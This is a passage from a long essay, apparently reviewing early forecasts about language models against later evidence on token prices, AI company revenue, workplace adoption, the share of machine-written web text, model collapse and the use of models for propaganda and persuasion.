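### The price of a token

In 2020 one cent bought 250 tokens from GPT-3, as *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* records, which is $40 per million. OpenAI's list prices for later models were:

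| Model | Date of price | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $40 | $40 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | $2 | $2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |

The price of a given level of ability has fallen far more consistently than the price of OpenAI's best model. GPT-4 cost about as much as GPT-3 had, while GPT-3.5, which was already much more useful than the original GPT-3, cost a twentieth as much. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and, later that month, GPT-6.1 Sol, which had nearly the same ability at a fifth of the price. Customers can also pay six times Astra's standard price to run it up to eight times as fast.

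In 2020 Finnveden worried that price would limit what people used the models for. He assumed that the price would grow in proportion to the number of parameters. At 1.4 tokens per word, he estimated that a model about 180 times the size of GPT-3 would cost one cent for each word it read or wrote, about the same as a person paid $10 an hour who handled 15 words a minute. He thought this price could make such a model much less useful for small, menial jobs as long as it was worse than a person at every task, though better hardware and methods might help a lot.

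At GPT-5's price, a written word costs about 0.0014 cents, roughly 700 times less than the level that worried Finnveden. The real gap is smaller because OpenAI also charges for the tokens a model generates while reasoning. Finnveden could not have known that, two years after he wrote, the Chinchilla result would lead developers to stop building ever larger models, which removed the main reason for his concern.

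If the price per token falls to a fifth, total spending still rises when people use more than five times as many tokens. A lower price makes new uses worthwhile, and these can take far more tokens than the old ones. With GPT-3, a 500-word draft took about 700 tokens and cost 3 cents. A coding agent sends files and the record of its earlier steps back to the model at each new step, so on a long task it might read 2 million tokens and write 200,000. At GPT-5's much lower prices, that comes to $4.50, or about 160 times the cost of the draft. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a $500 subscription with 25 times the usage allowance of its ordinary Plus plan, evidently for people who work this way.

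### Revenue

AI companies usually report annualised revenue, also called the run rate, which takes the revenue of a recent period and extends it to a full year. A company that took in $5 billion last month has a run rate of $60 billion. You and Bye give these figures for OpenAI and Anthropic together:

| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since the previous date, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
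| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 times |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7 times |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5 times |

Most forecasters expected much less. Superforecasters predicted a combined revenue run rate of $90 billion for the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd points out that even AI 2027 was too cautious, putting the leading AI company at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

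That is almost certainly too high. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's expectations. Their combined run rate was about $131 billion at the end of October, a quarter more than in August. At that pace, revenue would grow about two and a half times in a year, more slowly than in 2024 or 2025.

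These sums are only approximate because the two companies count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales of this kind. This is why news outlets, including Axios, had reported $70 billion for OpenAI in September. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that investors had received that figure so that they could compare OpenAI with Anthropic. The superforecasters' predictions were too low under either method. Reducing Anthropic's $81 billion in the same proportion as OpenAI's figure, which fell from $70 billion to $50 billion, still gives a combined total of about $108 billion.

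A fast-growing company's run rate is also much higher than the money it has received over the past year. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Doubling that gives $32.6 billion for a year, about half the run rate it reached by the end of July.

Forecasters who extended the trend did better than most. Early in 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's revenue could overtake OpenAI's by the middle of the year if recent growth continued, though it called this an aggressive way to forecast. Both companies reportedly expected slower growth than that. By the end of July, Anthropic was well ahead, and it would still have been ahead if OpenAI had used Anthropic's accounting.

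You and Bye ask whether revenue grows because the models improve or because more people adopt them. Growth from adoption has to slow once most potential customers have a model, but growth from improvement can continue for as long as developers find ways to make their models better. OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion in August 2026, while its weekly users increased by about half, so revenue per user roughly doubled. Much of the growth therefore came from people and firms who paid for more work, especially coding. You and Bye think coding agents crossed a threshold with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, as chatbots had with ChatGPT. On that view, growth comes in bursts, and its pace in 2027 depends on whether another such threshold is within reach.

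Higher benchmark scores don't guarantee more sales. GPT-6.2 Astra scored well, but its poor reception is at least partly to blame for OpenAI's flat revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini cites. One early tester "genuinely hated" some aspects of it. But OpenAI says its run rate from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

Anthropic has bet heavily on further growth. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, by the end of 2030. Spread over four years, that is about $113 billion a year, more than its current revenue run rate. But the company has also told investors that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

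### How much people use it at work

Figures from workplaces fit Finnveden's expectation of a slow introduction much better than ChatGPT's user numbers do.

Most of the LEAP panel expected 4% of work to be AI-assisted by the end of 2025, and the measured figure was 5.7%. Todd calls this a share of work tasks, but the forecast question, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, is about hours. The difference matters because a tool that cuts a two-hour job to ten minutes adds only ten minutes to the total AI-assisted time.

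A study had already estimated the share at about 4.1% in November 2024, so the typical expert was in effect forecasting no growth for a year. The same experts expected 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. If the share keeps growing by about 40% a year, as it did between the two measurements, it will reach 11% by the end of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2030. Todd's forecast of 12% by 2027 looks better than the panel's, though two survey results are very weak evidence of a trend. The median forecast on a small play-money prediction market is just under 10%, between the two.

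Surveys of firms get very different results from questions that sound the same. The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) summarises the results up to early 2026, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* continues the series into October. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

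| Survey | What counts as use | Date | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Producing goods or services, in the last two weeks | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| US Census Bureau | The same | late 2025 | about 10% |
| US Census Bureau | Any business function, in the last two weeks | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| US Census Bureau | The same | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Executives in four countries | Active use of AI | early 2026 | 69% |

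The jump from 10% to 17.3% comes mostly from a change in the survey question's wording. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, so a bakery that uses a chatbot only for advertising now counts. The rise from 17.3% to 24.6% is real growth, since the question stayed the same.

Firm size explains some of the gap between the Census figures and the 69%. The Census Bureau counts many tiny businesses, and large ones use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates averages of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. But even the largest firms are far below 69%, so the two-week limit and the choice of respondents must matter too. Depending on the survey, a forecast that "half of firms will use AI by 2027" has already come true or is still some way off.

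In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the same Census results, reporting in its title that adoption by large companies was trending down. Willison redrew the chart a year later, and it showed that use had risen steadily in firms of every size since February 2026, under a new survey question. Because the question changed, nobody can tell whether the earlier dip was real or noise.

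In all these surveys, a firm may count as a user even if only one employee uses a chatbot. Yotzov and colleagues also asked executives how much they used AI themselves. More than two thirds used it regularly, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week.

Even fewer people hand whole tasks to an agent. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports over 35 million weekly users for ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's agents for office work and programming, or about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The surveys don't directly measure whether firms have reorganised their work around AI, but few can have done so by early 2026, when nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

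## Effects on writing and the web

Text is easier to count than hours of AI-assisted work because so much of it is published on public websites. When GPT-3 came out in 2020, some people expected that readers would no longer be able to tell machine text from human text and that machines would soon write most of the web. Others expected that writers would have less work, or that language would either stop changing or change faster than before. Only the forecast that readers would be unable to tell the difference was supported by an experiment.

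### Whether readers can tell

OpenAI ran that experiment for the paper that introduced GPT-3. It gave eight sizes of the model the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site newser.com and had each size write an article of about 200 words for every title. The input also contained three other news articles to establish the genre. For each model, around 80 Americans read a mixture of real and generated articles and rated each on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". A program chose the outputs, so nobody could pick the best ones. OpenAI also tested deliberately bad articles from a tiny model to check that readers were paying attention.

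Readers classified 86% of articles correctly in the test with the bad model, 76% with the smallest GPT-3 and 52% with the full GPT-3, not counting "don't know" answers. The 95% confidence interval for the full model, 49% to 54%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI repeated the test with 12 longer Reuters stories, and readers' accuracy was again 52%. Nearly nine in ten readers thought a person had written the most convincing article, which was about a split in the United Methodist Church.

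The test was quite favourable to GPT-3, because the articles were short and some of the clues were factual errors that readers could spot only if they already knew the facts. Although readers could already mistake GPT-3's output for human writing, people still had to select the best of it for longer or more ambitious texts. In 2020 a Guardian headline presented an essay as written entirely by a robot, but Dale points out that editors had assembled it from the best parts of eight outputs. He also cites Gwern's estimate that about one in five pieces of fiction generated with GPT-3 was worth showing, compared with one in 100 for GPT-2.

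### The 90% claim

The best-known forecast about the web is that 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2026. It spread through *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on faked video and audio by Europol, the European Union's police agency. The report attributes the figure to "experts" but cites only *Deepfakes*, a 2020 book by the consultant Nina Schick. Reason's *That Time We Tried To Make Sense of a Statistic* traced the figure to a passage in the book about one expert, Victor Riparbelli. He ran Synthesia, a London start-up that sold AI-generated video, and his forecast was only about video.

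| Where the claim appears | Share | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schick's book, August 2020 | up to 90% | video | in as little as three to five years |
| Interview with Schick, April 2021 | up to 90% | audiovisual content online | end of the decade |
| Europol, 2022 | up to 90% | all online content | 2026 |
| *Dream machine*, June 2026 | 90% to 99% | all online content, including AI-assisted | 2030 |

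A businessman's hope for his own product had become an expert estimate about all online content, and neither the passage in the book nor Europol's report gives a calculation. In the April 2021 interview, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Schick called the figure a "punchy stat" but thought the direction was clear. She made a bolder prediction in *The hope and peril of synthetic content* (Schaefer, 2021), where she expected it to become increasingly evident within five to seven years that AI had at least partly generated all content.

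The "up to 90%" claim is also nearly impossible to prove wrong, since any lower share is consistent with it. If Europol's version is read as a forecast that most online text would be synthetic by 2026, it was wrong by a wide margin. *Dream machine* (2026) still repeats the claim, with a higher upper limit and a later date, and credits it to market research firms.

### How to estimate the share

Researchers can look for machine-written text by tracking changes in vocabulary, using a trained detector, or asking writers to disclose it. All three methods have errors large enough to change the result.

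Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic. Using more than 14 million biomedical abstracts, they projected how often each word would appear in 2024 from its trend in 2021 and 2022, then compared the projection with actual use. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The much more common word "potential" appeared in more abstracts than expected by 4.5% of the total, so at least that share must have been written or edited with a language model. Nearly all the words that surged in 2024 were matters of style, whereas those in earlier surges, such as "lockdown", were mostly about the subject of the research.

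Combining 222 rarer style words raised the minimum to 11%, and a separate group of ten common words gave almost the same figure. In the study's journal version, the minimum was 13.5%, or about 200,000 papers a year, according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts*.

These are minimums because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the listed words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found out how much this matters. Their starting point is

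q = (1 − β) × h + β × m

where q is the share of all documents that contain a word, h is the share of purely human documents that would contain it, m is the same share for AI-assisted documents, and β is the share of documents that are AI-assisted. It follows that β = (q − h) / (m − h). Nobody can observe m, but it can't exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − h) / (1 − h).

In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The older method would report the difference, 17%, as the minimum share of abstracts written with AI assistance. Dividing by 0.67, the share of abstracts expected not to contain the word, raises that minimum to 25%. If researchers count documents that contain at least one word from a long list, nearly every AI-assisted document qualifies, so the minimum is close to the true share. In simulated data this approach came within two percentage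 points of the right answer. For 2024 it gives 31% of abstracts, about twice what studies using the older method had found.

The weak point is h, the guess about how people would be writing today without language models. It becomes less reliable every year. Some people pick up words that the models overuse, while others avoid those words so their writing won't look machine-generated, and it's unclear which effect is stronger.

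A trained detector is a program that has learned to separate human from machine text using labelled examples. It wrongly flags some human texts and misses some machine ones. If it catches a share s of machine texts and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of all pages and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones. If it catches 90% of machine-written pages, about 9% of all pages are machine-written. If it catches only half, the share is nearly 17%.

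False alarms from AI detectors are easy to measure, since people wrote almost everything published before ChatGPT. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite found that three commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of older articles. On average, they missed 2% or less of the articles that current models had written from scratch. Graphite did not test them on drafts that a person had reworked, though many people use models this way. Detection can also be much harder in other languages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one detector caught only 15% of the machine-written text in a test outside English.

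AI-text detectors provide much better evidence about a large collection of texts than about a single one. If a competition received 1,000 stories written without AI, a detector with a 2% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 20 of them. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review because a detector had flagged almost all of it. The author denies using AI.

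*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of machine text in a whole collection from its word frequencies, rather than classifying each text. This method requires samples of machine text for comparison, and the estimate depends heavily on which samples are used. Holzwarth and colleagues mention two earlier studies of this type that estimated 18% and 35% for the same computer science abstracts.

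Many writers don't disclose their use of AI, even though disclosure should be the simplest way to measure it. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that by March 2025 a detector flagged 11.2% of papers in JAMA Network Open, a medical journal with a disclosure policy. Only a few papers acknowledged any use of AI. Mathematicians seem more open about it. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclose AI contributions. These can include ideas for proofs, so the figure is only partly about writing.

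### What the measurements show

The table gives the latest figure from each study. The newspaper figure comes from an audit of 1,500 American newspapers that Visokay and colleagues summarise. The 10% for English pages comes from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study. The last three rows are from Liang and colleagues. For the scientific papers, press releases and complaints, the sample covers the whole study period, but the share covers only the end of it.

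| Kind of text | Sample | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New web articles in English, mostly AI-written | 55,400 articles since 2020 | early 2026 | 50% |
| Web pages in all languages | 5.1 million pages since 2019 | August 2026 | 24% |
| Web pages in English | 10,000 pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| American newspaper articles | 186,000 articles | summer 2025 | 9% |
| Biomedical papers, anywhere in the text | 1.2 million papers | December 2025 | 89% |
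| Biomedical papers, abstract only | the same papers | December 2025 | 68% |
| Company press releases on Newswire | 537,000 releases from three services | September 2024 | 24% |
| Complaints about financial companies | 687,000 complaints | August 2024 | 18% |
| United Nations press releases | 16,000 releases | mid-2024 | 14% |

The 89% and 50% figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies count different things. A biomedical paper counts if a model helped with any part of it, even one paragraph, while an article counts for Graphite only if a model wrote or reworked most of it. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of random 255-word passages from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections.

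The two figures for web pages are harder to reconcile. Both studies used the Open Pangram detector on pages from the Common Crawl archive, but Bestvater and colleagues found AI text on 10% of English pages, while Visokay and colleagues got 33% for pages only in English. Bestvater and colleagues report what the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector on English pages, adjusted their sample to match the archive, and corrected for missed text. The formula shows that this correction can be large when a detector misses a lot of AI text. The narrow interval that Visokay and colleagues give for the whole web, 22.9% to 24.4%, assumes that their model of the detectors' errors is right. The gap between the two studies is a better guide to how uncertain the share is.

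The estimates show that AI text has become more common. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. But Graphite's estimate of the AI-generated share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

Both can be true because most web pages are old. Suppose publishers replace a fifth of all pages each year and models write half of the new ones. AI's share of the web would be 10% after one year, 18% after two and 24% after three, even though its share of new pages stayed at half. AI's share grows more slowly each year in this example, but its growth sped up on the real web, partly because models wrote a smaller share of new articles in 2023 than in 2025. The rest of the speedup may come from pages that Graphite leaves out, such as shop pages and small firms'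 sites.

Liang and colleagues also found a plateau. On Newswire, the share was about 24% both at the end of 2023 and nine months later. They suggest that everyone who wanted to use a model was already doing so, or that newer models had become harder to detect. For web articles, the first explanation seems more likely, since Graphite's detectors still caught at least 95% of the text from each of three recent models. Graphite guesses that publishers lost interest when such articles did badly in search results. The share of scientific papers written with AI assistance kept rising, from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025.

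Models seem to help most where people find it hard to write. In 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 72% of papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers, compared with 37% from countries where most are. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI text in complaints from areas with fewer graduates (19.9%) than in those from areas with more (17.4%). The difference between countries may be exaggerated, because native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting a model's odd phrases.

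### What people read

Most web pages have hardly any readers, so the share of pages with AI text is a poor measure of how much of it people see. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, a measure of how many important sites link to them. AI text appears on 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and Yahoo, and on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, which include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The least connected 99% of sites account for about four fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021. AI text appears on about 6% of government and university pages, compared with 29.5% of .com pages.

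PageRank can also be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on a site. By that measure, the best-connected sites have 4% of the pages but get about 30% of visits. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that someone clicking at random would land on AI text about 16% to 21% of the time, while a page drawn at random has a 24% chance of being AI text. Real people use search engines and have favourite sites, so their exposure may be lower still.

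Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online* reports Graphite's finding that people wrote 86% of the top results on Google and 82% of the articles that chatbots cite. Top results include many pages from before ChatGPT, which explains part of the gap between these figures and the 50% for new articles. Graphite, which sells advice on ranking well in search, suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human ones but has not measured this.

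### Writers, publishers and question sites

In 2021 nostalgebraist expected language models to automate routine language work, and the first products were already designed to do this. One product Dale lists supplied 200 personalised introductions for $9. AI researchers thought a machine-written bestseller was still decades away.

Models write half of new articles, but that share doesn't measure how much work writers have lost. If people keep writing 100 articles a week and models add another 100, the models' share is 50% even though no writer has lost work. Many of the models' articles may exist only because they cost almost nothing to produce. Measuring the effect on writers requires data on their jobs and pay.

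Freelance websites provide the best early evidence because they record both the jobs customers post and the work freelancers get. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on the website Upwork before and after ChatGPT's release. Those in the most exposed occupations, including writing and editing, got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less, relative to other freelancers. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that posts for writing jobs fell by about 30% relative to posts for jobs that need manual skills. The fall in posts is much larger, perhaps because freelancers who lose one kind of job can take another. Both studies cover only the first months after ChatGPT's release, when the models were far worse than today's.

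Question-and-answer sites can lose visitors and contributors because people can ask a chatbot instead. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity had fallen by about 25% relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Because the drop is relative to those sites, a general loss of interest among programmers is unlikely to explain it. The decline leaves fewer new answers available to the public, including to companies that train models on them.

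Models write some of the answers that remain. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) summarises earlier estimates that around 40% of contributions on Medium, a blogging site, and Quora, a general question site, were AI-generated. The estimate for Reddit posts up to July 2024 was 2.5%. Reddit's moderators introduced rules against AI content soon after ChatGPT came out, which may explain part of the difference.

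Publishers face a similar problem with search engines that answer questions directly. In a Pew study of Google searches in March 2025, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. Summaries appear more often for some kinds of question than others, so they may not have caused the whole difference. Birchall (2026) reports in Fortune that book publishers also face imitations of their titles and fabricated reviews.

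### Frozen or faster language

When GPT-3 was still new, Trott set out three possibilities in *Language models and language change, redux*. Models might have no effect on language. They might freeze it, because a program that predicts text from old text repeats old patterns. Or they might speed up change and push language in strange directions.

Bestvater and colleagues report that em dashes are about twice as frequent on web pages as in 2023, and that a set of words models tend to use, such as "tapestry" and "pivotal", has become more than twice as frequent. The em dash finding is stronger. Most of the increase in these words came in 2023, when they went from 12 per 10,000 words early in the year to 21 later on, and they had reached only 26 by 2026. Em dashes hardly increased until 2025. The two increases came at different times, perhaps because each generation of models has its own writing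 habits.

The speed of the change fits Trott's third possibility, but writing has become more uniform, as in his second. Before 2023, scientists in countries with few native English speakers used words typical of the models much less than native speakers. By 2025 the two groups used them about equally often. Most of this shift probably comes from scientists using models to edit their papers. Holzwarth and colleagues cite some evidence that people have begun to use the same words in speech, which would be a change in the language itself.

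### Training on machine text

Language models are trained on text from the web, so later models will be trained partly on the output of earlier ones. Researchers have long worried that this could make models steadily worse, as Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) notes. Researchers call this decline model collapse.

When models are trained on other models' output, rare expressions disappear first. If an expression has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in any given sentence, a sample of 1,000 sentences will lack it about 37% of the time. A model trained on a sample without it will hardly ever produce it, so a second model trained only on the first one's output will probably have no examples of it. Each generation can lose more expressions, cannot recover the lost ones, and also learns its predecessor's mistakes.

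Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and so on. They reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024) that the models got worse at predicting real text. Given the beginning of a passage about medieval buildings, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But the models deteriorated only slightly when the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in each round.

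Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024, that replacing all the old text in every round is unrealistic, because new text joins the old text on the web. In their experiments, models trained on the original data plus everything generated since did not collapse. In a simple mathematical case they worked out, every generation adds the same amount of error if its data replaces the last generation's, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the additions shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the total stays below 1.65 times the first generation's error.

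So far, the evidence favors the reply to Shumailov's warning about model collapse. Models have improved greatly since 2022, while AI text spread to perhaps a quarter of the web. Developers can still use archives from before ChatGPT. When they deliberately train on machine text, they can select it, for instance by keeping only programs that pass their tests, whereas each new model in Shumailov's experiments had to learn from whatever the previous one produced.

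A slower loss of variety would be harder to notice, because benchmarks mostly measure whether answers are correct, and a model can give correct answers in the same few phrases every time. Visokay and colleagues expect that, in the extreme, future models would write less and less like people and more like earlier models. The best protection is a large supply of new human writing, but fewer people now contribute to question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, which used to provide a lot of it.

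## Effects on propaganda and persuasion

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it worried more about people using machine-written text to deceive than about the amount of it. It thought people might use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and produce spam. Whether a better model makes propaganda more successful depends on whether propagandists' main obstacle was producing text, getting people to see it, or getting them to believe it. A language model mostly helps with producing text.

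### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI at first published only a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Dale records that versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI knew that other researchers could build their own copies, but it hoped the delay would limit how many organisations did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences.

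Many machine-learning researchers suspected that OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was a publicity stunt, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed it, according to *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET. In Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), Sam Bowman of New York University called the decision a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without making anyone safer in the long run. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and Nvidia, thought the risks were still very far away. Jeremy Howard, a founder of Fast.ai, thought OpenAI had done the right thing but explained it badly. The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had published a list of risks without a rigorous assessment, and that outsiders needed the model to study those risks.

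Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that secrecy is the wrong defence against a technology that deceives people. Knowing about photo editing makes people doubt a picture of Vladimir Putin riding a bear, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. In Zhang's view, Stalin could have his enemies removed from photographs because few people knew this was possible, and Photoshop has done little harm because everyone knows what it can do. Zhang therefore wanted the public to learn about text generators as soon as possible. Zhang also thought none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse.

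Despite the delay, several researchers reproduced the model in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, planned to publish his version in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to the company. Two computer science graduates published a full-sized copy in August, three months before OpenAI released its own.

OpenAI reported its findings in August and November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small gain over the 774-million version made OpenAI more comfortable releasing the full model. Its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and its detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector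 alone. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating.

This doesn't show that the staged release prevented anything. Misuse may have seemed rare because the best version was unavailable, because the model was not yet useful to propagandists, or because outsiders could not see it. OpenAI admitted it could not be aware of every threat.

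### Why GPT-3 seemed to offer propagandists little

OpenAI took up the question again in its 2020 GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues had been monitoring forums where people discuss misinformation, malicious software and fraud. They found a lot of talk about misusing GPT-2, mostly when language models were in the news, but few experiments and no successful use. Well-funded groups, such as those working for governments, don't discuss their plans on open forums, so OpenAI also consulted professional threat analysts, who had noticed no change in the operations that stood to gain from a language model.

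The assessment was that such groups might have little reason to invest much in the technology yet. Nobody had convincingly shown that models produced better text than existing methods, and ways to control what they wrote were at an early stage. Even if a social media bot wrote sensibly 99% of the time, a person would still have to read everything to catch the other 1%. Brown and colleagues expected that researchers would eventually build models reliable and controllable enough to interest these groups more.

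They saw the quality of the writing as the main obstacle. That part of the forecast was largely accurate. Later models are far easier to control, and propagandists did start to use them, though this doesn't show that their propaganda became more successful.

### Cheaper text, more actors, better messages

For CSET's 2021 report *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, Ben Buchanan and colleagues tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 was best at writing many varied short messages on one theme with little human help, and it did reasonably well at rewriting news from a chosen point of view. In a survey, the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. Buchanan and colleagues considered a flood of automated deception plausible but not inevitable. They advised defenders to target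 fake accounts rather than try to determine who wrote a text. This advice makes sense if accounts are harder to replace than text, so they already saw distribution as the weak point of such campaigns.

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest version of the forecast in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, which followed a workshop with 30 experts. Cheaper text would attract more propagandists and help firms that run campaigns for hire. Automatic writing would let propagandists run larger campaigns and afford personal conversations with their targets. Messages would also suit the audience's language and culture better, and would be harder for platforms to detect because they would no longer be copies of each other.

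The report also lists what a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that the text affects. A better model helps directly with the first need and may help with the last if its text is more convincing, but it does much less for distribution.

A propagandist can save money even with an unreliable model if its drafts are quick to check. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) used reported Russian wages to estimate that a human-written post cost about 44 cents, with a range of 6 cents to $1.91. A model that produced usable text about a quarter of the time would save money, and a very reliable one could cut the cost of writing by up to 70%.

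A 70% saving on writing might be decisive for a small group but would matter little to a government. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian company behind many fake accounts around the 2016 American election, had an estimated budget of $10 million in 2014 and probably spent about half of it on wages. Even if every employee had done nothing but write, the saving would have been $3.5 million. Musser also points out that for some operations writing may cost less than maintaining accounts and finding channels. He found that monitoring by AI companies does little to raise a propagandist's costs when there are models anyone can download, a problem that also applied to withholding GPT-2.

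When someone has to read every message that arrives, the main obstacle to a persuasion campaign is writing the messages. In 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation in Idaho on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Volunteers later couldn't tell them from human comments. In another experiment, researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics and equally often on others. Neither the student nor the researchers had to build an audience. But social media users can scroll past a post, so doubling the number of posts may not double the number that people read.

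### What the persuasion experiments found

In a survey experiment published in 2024, Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested whether propaganda written by GPT-3 was as persuasive as propaganda written by people. They used articles from real covert campaigns and surveyed over 8,000 Americans. About 24% of people who had read no article agreed with the articles' main claims, compared with 47% of those who had read the original article and 44% of those who had read GPT-3's version. When a person edited the instructions or picked the best outputs, GPT-3's articles could be as persuasive as the originals. These results support the forecast that models would replace writers, but give little reason to think that the models' text would be more persuasive.

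Conversation looked like a bigger change, because a chatbot can answer objections, unlike a leaflet. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this kind of persuasion on 76,977 British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a view from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants had to reply only twice to get paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

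A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message by the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the effect was still there a month later, or roughly 4 points. The study also measured what made the models more persuasive:

| Change | Additional shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 points (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
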